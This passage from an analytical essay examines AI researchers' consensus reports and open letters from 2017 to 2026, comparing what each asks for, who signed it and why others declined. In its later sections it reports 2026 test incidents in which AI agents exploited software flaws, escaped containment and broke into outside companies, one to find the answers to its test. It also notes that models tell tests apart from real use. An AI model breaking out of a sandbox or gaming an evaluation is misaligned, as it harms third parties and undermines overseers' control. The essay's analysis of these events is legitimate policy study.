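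The organisers' account of this procedure mentions no votes, minority statements or rejected proposals, so a reader can't tell whether a missing topic was discussed and rejected or never came up. The organisers do acknowledge disagreement over definitions. Because researchers use terms like "AGI" in incompatible ways, the drafters included a glossary explaining their own usage and said they didn't claim it was better than anyone else's. This is a sensible way to keep disputes over terms from delaying everything else, and anyone drafting a commitment could do the same, provided the commitment doesn't depend on what the disputed term means.

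The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, with participants from 13 countries. All eight committee members returned and six new members joined, including Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner in China, and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The contributors now included staff of Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The drafting procedure was nearly the same, and its account again mentions no dissent.

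The content changed more. The 2025 text had three parts: assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling them after release. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) added a fourth, on how society can withstand failures and misuse, because a growing number of incidents had shown that prevention wasn't enough. They also published a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents. One is "least privilege", a security term for giving a system only the access its task requires. Another is "interruptibility", meaning that people can stop an agent while it is running.

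These principles are closer to a commitment than a research agenda is, because an engineer could adopt them immediately. Tools already exist for some of them, but the ones about interactions among many agents still need basic research.

Many people could agree on research priorities even though researchers split three ways on whether to slow down, partly because adding a topic to the list doesn't require anyone to stop doing anything. The 2025 drafters tried to include the topics that participants suggested, so they could often settle a dispute by adding an item. That doesn't work for a limit, because a given training run is either allowed or it isn't. Research also appeals to people on both sides of the argument about risk, as the surveys showed, and most researchers would like more funding.

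Competitors also lose little by cooperating in what both editions call "areas of mutual interest". Both compare this to Boeing and Airbus, which share safety information while competing for customers. A company is much more likely to lose something from limits on what it may build or release.

Both editions excluded AI policy research from their scope and treated red lines as a subject for further work. The 2026 priorities included "defining clear, operationalizable red lines" for AI systems that undermine human control, a goal people can support without agreeing on any specific red line.

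Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough without stronger incentives and accountability. If they are right, agreement on research leaves out much of what is needed.

### A report without recommendations

The *International AI Safety Report* is a different kind of consensus report because its writers don't have to eliminate disagreement. Governments asked for it after the first AI Safety Summit in 2023, and Bengio chairs it. The second edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), appeared in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts.

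A team of over 30 people wrote it. Outside specialists commented on early drafts, and three groups then reviewed a combined draft: a panel of experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, a group of senior advisers, and representatives of companies and civil society. The writers took up comments "where appropriate" and had the final say, so no reviewer, including a government's nominee, could veto a sentence.

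When experts disagree, a report they draft together can state the disagreement. For example, the second International AI Safety Report notes that some people expect new work to make up for job losses while others expect employment and wages to fall significantly, according to Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026). The report also treats everything from a plateau to a dramatic acceleration in AI progress up to 2030 as plausible.

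The International AI Safety Report attracted people who would be unlikely to sign the same open letter. Hinton, Russell and Narayanan were all senior advisers, and Kapoor was one of the writers. But their involvement is weaker evidence of agreement than a signature would be. According to its disclaimer, the report doesn't necessarily represent the views of anyone who worked on it, including Bengio, its chair, and the writers make no policy recommendations. Speaking separately to Transformer as a researcher, Bengio said he thinks countries have a rational interest in an international agreement.

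The writers also narrowed the 2026 edition to focus on risks from the most capable systems, leaving out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explain that a new United Nations panel will deal with these broader concerns. That division of labour is reasonable, but it gives researchers who care most about the omitted topics less reason to see the report as theirs.

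A text can lose support even if it makes no demands. Bengio confirmed that the United States, which backed the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, declined to back the second.

The report can supply shared facts for a commitment. For instance, it describes how models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes safety testing before release less reliable. People drafting a promise to test models would need to know that, whatever they think about the risk of extinction.

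### From Ditchley Park to London

The boldest texts come from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between senior scientists from China and the West. Bengio, Russell, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the Chinese company Baidu, convened the first in October 2023 at Ditchley Park, near Oxford.

The 19 signatories of a joint statement agreed that AI may pose an existential risk in the coming decades. They wanted mandatory registration of powerful models, and the immediate shutdown of any system that crossed certain red lines, along with all its copies. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and on governments to fund academic and non-profit work in at least the same proportion (reprinted in CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*,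 2023).

The *Science* policy paper, first released the same month, contained a very similar demand. Bengio, Russell and Hadfield signed both texts, so the two groups didn't arrive at the same number independently. None of the 19 listed a current job at a company that trains frontier models, and agreeing on a third is much easier for people whose employers wouldn't have to pay for it.

At Ditchley, the scientists called for red lines but didn't specify any. They specified some in Beijing in 2024, and Hinton joined the signatories. According to the summary in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024), the red lines would prohibit developing AI systems that can autonomously replicate or improve themselves, seek power or deceive their creators, as well as systems that enable people to build weapons of mass destruction or conduct cyberattacks. This was a real achievement for a group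 drawn from two rival powers. But the summary doesn't include a threshold for how much help with a cyberattack would be too much, which matters because any good programming assistant provides a little.

In Venice that September, the scientists proposed that developers show the authorities that their systems won't cross such lines. They acknowledged that this would take more scientific agreement on what the lines are. They also suggested that states could give AI engineers an individual duty to protect the public, like the one doctors and lawyers have. Unlike most proposals in these texts, this one would place a burden on members of the signatories' own profession.

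The published copies of the Venice statement set different targets for independent safety research funds. The version Gardels printed calls for the funds to eventually reach "a third" of AI research and development, while the archived copy of IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) calls for "a significant fraction". It is unclear which wording came first. "A significant fraction" has the same weakness here as in the Schuett survey.

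The group met again in Shanghai in July 2025 to discuss AI deception, and in London in April 2026. The London statement, which Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) reproduces in full, is narrower and more practical. The signatories warned that within a year, attackers with very few resources would have some hacking abilities that only states had before. They asked governments and developers to set thresholds for hacking ability that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to back this up because they didn't trust voluntary commitments alone.

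The London statement also makes the Beijing red line on cyberattacks look less firm. Its signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already carry out offensive operations that once took specialists weeks. By Gardels' summary, those systems seem to be at or past the line. The Ditchley text would have required shutting them down, but the signatories asked instead for identity checks, early access for defenders and monitoring for misuse. Perhaps the line was too vague to tell when a system had crossed it, or perhaps the scientists decided that a shutdown was no longer realistic. Either way, agreeing on a red line in advance did not settle what to do when a system reached it.

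### Who was in the room

Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, sits on the committee behind the Singapore Consensus and co-founded IDAIS. Russell, Yao and Zhang, the other founders of IDAIS, are senior advisers to the report and sat on the 2026 Singapore committee. The Singapore drafters also used the report as source material. Agreement among these texts is therefore much weaker evidence of a wide consensus than agreement among three separate groups would be.

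It also strengthens the complaint that organisers choose people who are likely to agree. LeCun and Gebru, for example, don't appear among the contributors to either Singapore edition, or among the report's writers and senior advisers. They may have declined or not been asked. Open letters avoid this problem because anyone eligible can sign, but most signatories have no say in the wording.

Some organisers did look for opponents, however. The Forecasting Research Institute chose its participants because they disagreed, and the Georgetown workshop set out to find disputes. The report's writers worked with both Kapoor and Narayanan. These efforts had their own biases. The institute found its concerned group through its funder's contacts, and the people who wrote the joint list had all volunteered to work on it.

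I think the complaint is right about some of the agreements and wrong about others, and the division is fairly clear.

People who expect very different futures also endorsed audits, transparency and incident reporting in the Asterisk article, so the choice of participants can't explain the support for those measures. It could well explain the support for spending a third of budgets on safety, or for shutting down any system that crosses a red line, because no exercise that deliberately brought in opponents produced either proposal. The closest was the joint position that current AI systems shouldn't control critical systems.

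A much more open process, the six months of consultations before a 2026 United Nations meeting on AI governance, offers a little more evidence. It drew over 1,500 written submissions. According to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, most groups ranked safety first, and only governments ranked building up countries' AI capacity above it. Although people who write to the UN about AI are not a random sample and may mean very different things by "safety", no committee had picked them for their views.

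Organisers could answer much of the complaint by publishing a list of everyone they invited, including those who declined or who left because they couldn't accept the text. The lists for Singapore and the International Report include only the people who took part.

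## What AI researchers' joint statements have asked for, 2017 to 2026

The experts described above negotiated their wording, sometimes for weeks. An open letter is quicker to produce because a few people write it and everyone else only decides whether to sign.

Of nine prominent joint statements from 2017 to 2026, only the 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons contains a commitment by the signatories about their own conduct. In the other eight, the signatories express a concern or a set of values, or ask someone else to act. The signature counts below are the latest available, and some are still growing.

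| Text | Organiser | What it asks or promises | Of whom | Checkable? | Signatories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar AI Principles, 2017 | Future of Life Institute | Follow 23 general principles | AI researchers and policymakers | No | 5,720, of whom 1,797 work in AI or robotics |
| Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge, July 2018 | Future of Life Institute | Take no part in making, trading or using such weapons | The signatories (it also asks governments for laws) | Partly | 5,218, including companies |
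| Pause letter, March 2023 | Future of Life Institute | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months | All AI laboratories | Partly | 31,810 researchers and others |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Center for AI Safety | Treat extinction risk from AI as a global priority | Nobody named | No | Hundreds of scientists and public figures in the first week |
| Safe harbour letter, March 2024 | Shayne Longpre and other researchers | Protect good-faith testers from lawsuits and account bans | AI companies | Yes | Over 100 researchers and others at launch |
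| Global Call for AI Red Lines, September 2025 | CeSIA, The Future Society and CHAI | Agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 | Governments | The deadline only | Over 200 people and 70 organisations |
| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Future of Life Institute | Prohibit superintelligence until two conditions hold | Nobody named | No | 134,015 members of the public, including experts |
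| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Company employees | Support work on tools for slowing AI development | US government | Barely | 1,386 company employees |
| Containment letter, October 2026 | Academics | Keep models that can hack offline by default; create a standards body; report failures | Organisations that build, deploy or test such models | Partly | 499 scientists |

### General principles, then a promise

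In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975 to discuss limits on genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers and other invited thinkers attended, according to *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, and the conference produced 23 principles. One is that teams developing AI should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Almost anyone could agree to that without changing how they work. The principles include no start date, no way to check compliance and no penalty.

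Less than a third of the people who signed the Asilomar principles were AI or robotics researchers. The article on the conference reports 1,797 researchers and 3,923 others, which add up to the total of 5,720 in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters*. California's legislature later adopted a resolution, proposed in 2023, that supports the principles as guiding values, according to AGORA's *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023*. A resolution of this kind doesn't oblige companies to do anything.

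The *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (Future of Life Institute, 2018) includes all three kinds of joint text. Its signatories warn that lethal autonomous weapons would be destabilising and call on governments to pass laws against them. Because such laws don't yet exist, they also pledge that "we will neither participate in nor support" the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons.

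The pledge specifies who acts and what they refrain from doing. It applies from signing and has no end date. It also describes the weapons as ones that select and engage targets without human intervention. But the word "support" is much less clear. For example, a researcher might publish a better method for recognising vehicles in photographs, and an army might then use it in a drone. Two signatories could reasonably disagree about whether that researcher broke the pledge.

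An outsider could check compliance if a signatory's company announced a contract for such a weapon, but probably not if the contract were secret. The pledge includes no penalty, although a signatory who openly built such a weapon would presumably be embarrassed.

When the institute announced the pledge in July 2018, 2,400 individuals and more than 160 companies and organisations, including Google DeepMind, had signed it (Future of Life Institute, 2018). It now has 5,218 signatories. On the pledge's page, the institute also lists 30 countries that endorsed a ban at the United Nations, noting that they did so independently of the pledge.

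### A pause and a single sentence

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The request was far more specific than the Asilomar principles because it set out who should stop doing what, when and for how long. The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't agree quickly.

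"Pause Giant AI Experiments", the 2023 open letter, didn't explain how anyone would verify the pause it requested on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Outsiders usually can't see what a company is training, and it is hard to know how powerful a model will be before it is finished. A company could have started a large training run and sincerely claimed not to know whether the result would beat GPT-4. A limit on computing power would have been easier to apply, because a company can estimate how much a training run will use before starting it.

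The letter attracted 31,810 signatures. The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concludes that it made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace. Companies didn't pause, but it is hard to prove that the letter had no effect, since nobody knows how fast they would have gone without it.

Two months later the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement of 22 words. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers deliberately left all five questions unanswered. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said at the time that the statement was short so that scientists who disagreed about the most likely risks or the best solutions could all sign it.

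The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* gives another purpose, which is to create "common knowledge" that many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. A worried researcher may keep quiet for fear that colleagues will laugh, and a long list of respected names makes that fear less reasonable. A statement of concern can therefore be useful even if it contains no commitment that anyone could break.

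The Center for AI Safety reported that hundreds of AI scientists and public figures had signed within about a week. They included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Signing didn't require them to change anything at their companies. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of how rarely AI safety and AI ethics papers engage with each other, also signed. The center labels many signatories "AI scientists", including Kasirzadeh and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, so any count of researchers depends on how broadly the center uses the term.

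Some progressives in the AI community had objected that the pause letter distracted people from present harms. According to Time, Hendrycks answered that the new statement covered both near-term and long-term risks. But the one-sentence statement mentions no near-term harm from AI, so anyone who cares mainly about biased decisions would have only his word that it covers them.

Later that year, governments held the first AI Safety Summit and commissioned the international report that Bengio chairs. ChatGPT had also become very popular by then, so the timing alone doesn't show that either text led to the summit.

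### Protection for people who test models

In March 2024 Shayne Longpre of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and other researchers published a letter asking AI companies to protect people who test their models for flaws. These testers may have to break a company's terms of service, for example by trying to make the model produce forbidden content, and can lose their accounts or face a lawsuit. The signatories asked for a legal "safe harbour", a promise not to sue people who test in good faith and disclose their findings responsibly, and for protection against account suspensions.

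This letter is the easiest of the nine texts to check, because anyone can read a company's terms of service and see whether they include the promise. It sets no deadline, though it comes closest to having a penalty, since a tester could probably cite the promise in court if the company sued anyway.

It drew signatures from people with different views of AI's risks. Someone who fears rogue AI wants outsiders to look for dangerous capabilities, and someone who studies discrimination needs much the same access to look for bias, so each could sign without accepting the other's view of what matters most.

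A year later, the joint list from "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" included a safe harbour for safety researchers. This isn't independent support, because Kapoor co-wrote both "AI as Normal Technology" and the paper that made the case for the 2024 letter.

### Two calls for prohibitions in 2025

The Global Call for AI Red Lines came from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley. Its signatories asked governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026. *Over 200 Leaders Demand Binding Global AI Rules Before It's Too Late* (Jackson, 2025) reports that they divided possible limits into uses of AI, such as impersonating a human, and behaviours of AI systems, such as replicating without human involvement. They gave these as examples and left governments to choose the actual limits.

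The call therefore makes clear who should act and sets a firm deadline, but anyone checking in January 2027 could only see whether governments had agreed on something. According to Jackson, the call suggests that countries could draft red lines, scientists could publish standards for verifying them, international forums could endorse them, and a treaty could follow. The scientists who signed could have promised to write those standards themselves, without waiting for any government, but they only presented this as a possibility.

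In May 2026, participants at the second Singapore meeting listed defining usable red lines among their research priorities, so they still regarded the definitions as unfinished about seven months before the deadline.

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, as well as "strong public buy-in" (BetaKit's *Canadian AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton join global call*). The statement doesn't say who should impose the prohibition or how anyone would detect a violation. Its two conditions are also hard to apply. If 70% of AI researchers thought superintelligence would be safe, some people would call that a broad consensus and others would disagree.

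Even signatories interpreted the statement differently. According to The Decoder, Russell said it wasn't "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. The text does call for a prohibition, though Russell has a point that developers could end it by meeting the conditions.

No prohibition followed in the United States, where many of the leading companies are based. NDTV's *Experts Urge "Immediate Changes" To Prevent Rogue AI* reported that the country had no federal law specifically governing these models as of October 2026.

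### "Pacing the Frontier", phrase by phrase

"Pacing the Frontier" asks for much less than a slowdown in AI, though people often describe it as a call for one and many of its signatories may want one. When it appeared on 28 July 2026, it had 1,134 signatories, all employees of companies building frontier AI (SiliconANGLE, 2026). By September it had 1,386.

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) begins with the possible benefits of AI. The signatories then write that leading companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They add that society "may need the option to buy time", but that the tools for slowing everyone down together don't exist.

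The request that follows has several parts, and each one moves it further from an actual slowdown:

- The US government should act, though none of the signatories can make it do so.
- It should "support" something, which could mean anything from paying for it to praising it.
- The thing to support is an international effort, which other countries would have to join.
- That effort would "develop" tools, both technical and governmental.
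- Someone could later use those tools to pace automated AI development.

The US government could do everything the signatories requested without requiring any company to delay a training run. Requiring a delay would take a separate decision, once the tools existed. This probably helped the statement attract support from people who disagree about whether to slow down, since someone content with the current pace can still want a reliable way to slow down. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that the world must slow the race, while Ilya Sutskever, the head of the company Safe Superintelligence, warned that a bad implementation could make things worse.

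Judged by the five questions, the statement has large gaps. The actor is clear, but the act is vague and there is no date. An outsider could check whether the government had announced a programme, but couldn't easily tell whether it amounted to support for "the technical and governance tools needed", because the statement doesn't name any tools. One such tool might be a way to confirm from outside that a rival has stopped a training run, which would matter a lot to a company deciding whether to stop its own. There is no consequence if the government ignores the request.

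The signatories include the chief scientists of OpenAI, Meta AI and Thinking Machines, Google DeepMind's co-founder Shane Legg, and several founders of Anthropic. These leaders could assign staff to build some of these tools without asking any government. John Schulman of Thinking Machines said in his comment that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. The statement could have included a promise to do so, although junior employees might have found it harder to sign because they can't assign staff.

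In September 2026 the heads of major AI companies urged the United Nations to regulate the technology (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The White House accord came the same month, but it concerns oversight within each company and wouldn't let companies slow down together. Both came after the summer's break-ins, which gave companies and officials reasons to act whether or not their employees had signed anything.

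### The containment letter

The October letter, *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), is more concrete. It is less than a page long and has its own website. David Lie, a professor at the University of Toronto, said he and others drafted it after talking with people in both AI and computer security (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

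The drafters faced a disagreement about what had gone wrong in the summer. They wrote that one can view the break-ins as evidence that AI systems need better alignment, and also as careless security, and they called for work on both. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this kind of agreement "incompletely theorized", because people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. The security explanation is close to LeCun's, but he still didn't sign.

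The letter makes three recommendations.

**Containment.** The letter says organisations that develop, deploy or test "cyber-capable" models should immediately adopt strong containment and "initially default to airgapping", which means disconnecting a model from the internet. This answers the first three questions well. But the letter doesn't define "cyber-capable", and most good programming assistants can find some security flaws. If the term covered all of them, a strict rule would take many commercial products offline, because customers reach them through the internet. The word "default" allows exceptions, and the letter accepts elsewhere that some models will be connected, but it doesn't say who may grant an exception or on what grounds.

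The letter calls for an international body to set standards for giving models more access safely and to keep a record of containment failures. It says this should happen "in consultation with governments" and experts, but doesn't say who should set up the body or by when.

Organisations must report to the body any security incidents involving containment failures, and the reports must "eventually" become public. There is no deadline, so a company could wait two years to publish and still claim to comply.

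A promise to test offline would be difficult to check without inspectors inside the laboratory, because outsiders usually can't see whether a machine has a network connection. Even victims may not notice a break-in. After reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, Anthropic found three cases in which its models had broken into real companies, and two of the companies learned of it from Anthropic (InfoCom's *Έκκληση επιστημόνων για απομόνωση μοντέλων AI μετά τις παραβιάσεις σε δοκιμές* (2026)). In those cases, a testing partner's environment had stayed connected to the internet by mistake. Such a promise wouldn't have prevented that unless somebody had also checked the connection.

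Some news reports made the letter sound tougher than it is. Infobae's *Más de 400 científicos acusaron a los laboratorios de IA de negligencia* (2026) says the signatories accused the laboratories of irresponsible negligence and consider the voluntary White House accord insufficient. The letter presents carelessness as one of two ways to see the incidents, and it doesn't mention the accord. The headline of Nichols' article refers to an international "regulator", but the body the letter proposes would write standards and keep records. The signatories didn't ask for it to have the power to fine anyone or block a release.

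The signatories also made no promises of their own, although the first recommendation covers every organisation that tests such models, including universities. Academics also help to build the tests. Dawn Song, a Berkeley professor who is also a vice president at Meta, describes ExploitGym as part of her team's evaluation work. In ExploitGym, AI agents try to turn 898 real software flaws into working attacks. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's models were taking this test when they broke into Hugging Face. Signatories who run tests like these could have added a sentence committing their own laboratories to follow the first and third recommendations from then on. That commitment would have covered fewer people than the demand does, but they could have kept it without anyone else's cooperation.

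The signatories are unusually mixed for an AI safety letter. They include well-known security researchers such as Dan Boneh and Lorrie Cranor, AI researchers such as Yejin Choi and Thomas Dietterich, and Aylin Caliskan, who is known for her work on bias in language models. The two research leads of the Canadian AI Safety Institute also signed (Global News' *AI hacking will be more common if changes aren’t made, scientists warn*). Containment seems to be a good subject for bringing these groups together, since poor security already causes harm and could lead to much greater harm.

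On 9 November 2026 the French government announced a joint text signed by governments and seven companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The signatories supported independent evaluations and better incident reporting, and the developers agreed to plan ways of interrupting their models (Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026)). The announcement didn't include a timetable or penalties. The reporting provision resembles the scientists' third recommendation, but governments were already discussing incident reporting. About two weeks before the scientists' letter appeared, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, had proposed an international "technology stability board" whose tasks would include it.

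### Do specific texts win fewer signatures?

The vague superintelligence statement has 134,015 signatures, and the much more detailed containment letter has 499. At first glance, these totals seem to support what organisers of open letters often assume, that every added detail reduces the number of signatures.

In other comparisons, the more specific and demanding statement attracted more signatures. The pause letter set a threshold and a minimum duration, and asked powerful companies to stop their most important work, yet it attracted 31,810 signatures. An earlier letter from the same institute attracted 11,251, although its request for research on making AI robust and beneficial was uncontroversial. The Red Lines call did not specify the red lines and had just over 200 individual signatories.

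The best comparison in favour of the claim concerns autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's earlier letter against them has 34,378 signatures, more than six times as many as its 2018 pledge. The biggest difference between the two is that people who signed the pledge made a promise about their own conduct. When the institute launched the pledge, it called it the first concrete action after years of voicing concerns. Some people may have skipped the pledge because they felt they had already signed something on the subject. The comparison also concerns whether people are less willing to sign a statement that binds them, which is a separate question from whether they are less willing to sign a specific one.

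Raw signature totals aren't enough to settle the question, mainly because the statements were open to different groups. "Pacing the Frontier" was for employees of frontier AI companies, while anyone could sign the superintelligence statement. By Andrew Trask's count, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed the employees' statement on the first day. The superintelligence statement would need hundreds of millions of signatures to reach the same share of the world's population. A third letter on autonomous weapons, for health professionals, has only 276 signatures, but that low total isn't evidence that doctors support such weapons.

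Organisers also check signatures differently. The Future of Life Institute says it confirms email addresses, removes duplicates and has a staff member review every signature it publishes. It marks a signature as "verified" only after an extra step, such as contacting the person directly. These checks don't establish whether a signatory knows anything about AI. The containment letter lists each signatory's title, university and country, so readers can look them up.

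Who signs also depends on the organiser's reach and on personal networks. The Future of Life Institute has a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers and displays its letters together, so someone who comes to sign one sees the others. According to Nichols, nearly 70 of the containment letter's first 400 or so signatories were Canadian. The letter drew signatories from 34 countries, but at least one of its drafters works in Toronto, which probably explains part of the Canadian share.

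The ranking by signatures can reverse depending on when they are counted. Early reports gave the superintelligence statement more than 1,000 signatures, fewer than "Pacing the Frontier" had on its first day. Its wording hasn't changed, but it now has nearly a hundred times as many as the employees' statement. News reports from the day the containment letter was released range from "more than 200" signatories to 463, and a copy of the letter's own page from that day showed 420. By 19 October there were 499. A letter published just after a series of break-ins also has an advantage unrelated to its wording.

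A fair test would randomly assign eligible people to see either a vague or a specific version of a text, then compare how many in each group signed. Without such a test, it is more informative to follow the same individuals from text to text. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in 2023. Neither had signed the Red Lines call when it appeared two years later, and Jackson sees its demand for binding rules as the crucial difference. Amodei then signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks for tools and does not bind anyone. This fits the idea that people who run companies avoid signing texts that could restrict those companies, but two people are very weak evidence. Wojciech Zaremba, another founder of OpenAI, signed all three texts.

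## Why researchers sign or refuse to sign

A researcher's name may be missing from a joint statement because nobody asked them, because they disagree with the text, or because they agree with it but still chose not to sign. The list of signatures doesn't show which reason applies. Drafters can sometimes address disagreement by changing the text, but new wording won't help someone who worries about an employer's reaction. The best way to tell these obstacles apart is to read researchers' own explanations, although few of those who refuse publish them.

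### Disagreeing with the text

The March 2023 pause letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Within days, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the paper, published a reply through Gebru's institute, DAIR (2023). They argued that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing: companies exploited workers and took people's data, synthetic media spread prejudice and misinformation, and power was concentrating in a few hands. They also objected to phrases like "powerful digital minds", which in their view exaggerate what the systems can do and shift responsibility from the builders to the machines. They wanted laws that would make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do.

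The letter addressed present harms somewhat more than its four critics claimed. Its drafters asked for liability when AI causes harm and for watermarks to help people tell real media from synthetic, but they left out the workers. The critics had proposed watermarks themselves in 2021 and still supported them.

The critics also claimed more broadly that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms. The best reply is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). In three online experiments, 10,800 participants saw news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, about its immediate effects on society, or about its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about current harms, which worried them much more than catastrophe did.

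That is good evidence about ordinary readers, but it doesn't settle the question for funders and regulators, who have limited money and time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats that question as open. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) challenges another version of the argument, which blames talk of extinction for hype and investment in AI, on the grounds that ChatGPT's success could explain both the investment and the fear. But it concedes that technology executives who resist regulation and promote self-regulation could distract from current harms.

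Many people who signed the pause letter shared the critics' concerns. For *Why They're Worried*, a paper for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories and got 37 contributions, including 21 interviews. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic scenario in parts of the letter. Their worries included misinformation, lost jobs and concentrated power. The sample is small and the paper isn't peer reviewed, but the responses suggest that a paragraph on present harms would have suited many signatories.

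An extra paragraph might not have won over the four critics, though, because they also objected to the letter's organiser, the Future of Life Institute. They described it as a "longtermist organization", meaning one that gives great moral weight to the far future, and called longtermism a dangerous ideology. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that the letter's priorities benefited the institute's supporters.

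Yann LeCun disagrees about what went wrong in the summer of 2026. He thinks the incidents were "totally preventable" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). He said the agents did what people had asked, and the supposedly sealed test environments were leaky and badly designed. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, largely agrees. She says that basic engineering practices could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that talk of autonomous models lets OpenAI avoid responsibility (AI Now Institute, *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*).

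The way the models got out is the strongest evidence on the other side. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* summarises OpenAI's account, in which the models exploited a previously unknown software flaw, gained extra access rights and reached a machine with an internet connection. They then inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers to their test. LeCun has a point, because better isolation would probably have stopped them. But isolation has to improve as models get better at finding flaws, which is a harder engineering problem than fixing one flaw. A Scientific American article quoted a computer scientist who denied that the agent had run amok, but it also stressed how hard such systems are to contain.

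Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points to reports of other worrying behaviour by OpenAI's models that leaky test environments don't explain as easily. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He knows the systems far better than most outsiders, but an unsolved scientific problem also makes OpenAI look better than carelessness would.

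LeCun's diagnosis gives him no obvious reason to reject the October containment letter, because its drafters asked for better containment. Perhaps nobody invited him to sign it, but his interview with Forlini suggests another possible reason for his absence. He said that many people working in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruists, and that warnings of extinction are destructive. Someone with that view may decline to sign a text they mostly agree with because of who else signed it.

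Dean Ball, the main author of the White House's AI Action Plan, thought people could sign the 2025 superintelligence statement only because nobody had turned it into a policy. He argued that any working version "would not feel nice to sign" (reported by thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). A prohibition would need global coordination to work, and Ball feared this would mean a global organisation with almost unchecked power.

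The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ball that people can first show that they share a goal and then work out a plan. Max Tegmark, whose institute organised the statement, pointed out that campaigners called for a ban on child labour without first defining "child" or "labour". Ball answered that child labour laws are far easier to implement. The comparison also leaves out the hardest part of banning superintelligence, which is that a ban in one country could just move the work elsewhere, whereas a country can protect the children in its own factories whatever its neighbours do. A commentator called Simeon addressed Ball's premise more directly, arguing that societies already ban unsafe technologies without centralising power.

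Ball then said he would have kept quiet if the statement had said "we shouldn't do this ever", though thezvi doubts this. Ball objected to the condition that developers first show superintelligence to be safe, because he couldn't see how existing research could continue under it. His objection surprised Daniel Kokotajlo, who had assumed the drafters added the condition as a concession to people like Ball.

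The following July, Ball signed "Pacing the Frontier". He said he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but that having no plan for doing it would be negligent. Signing was consistent with his earlier objection, because the signatories asked for a mechanism and left open whether to use it. But he had also joined OpenAI, which endorsed the statement, so the text may not be the only reason he signed.

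One participant in an online discussion of the 2023 pause letter liked the idea of a six-month pause but refused to sign because of a single promise. The letter called on laboratories to spend the pause developing protocols that would make AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt", and the participant didn't believe that any audit or protocol could prove that much. They imagined that companies would adopt some protocols and declare them sufficient. If a signatory then objected that no adequate protocols existed, the companies could fairly ask why that person had signed a letter saying they could be found in six months.

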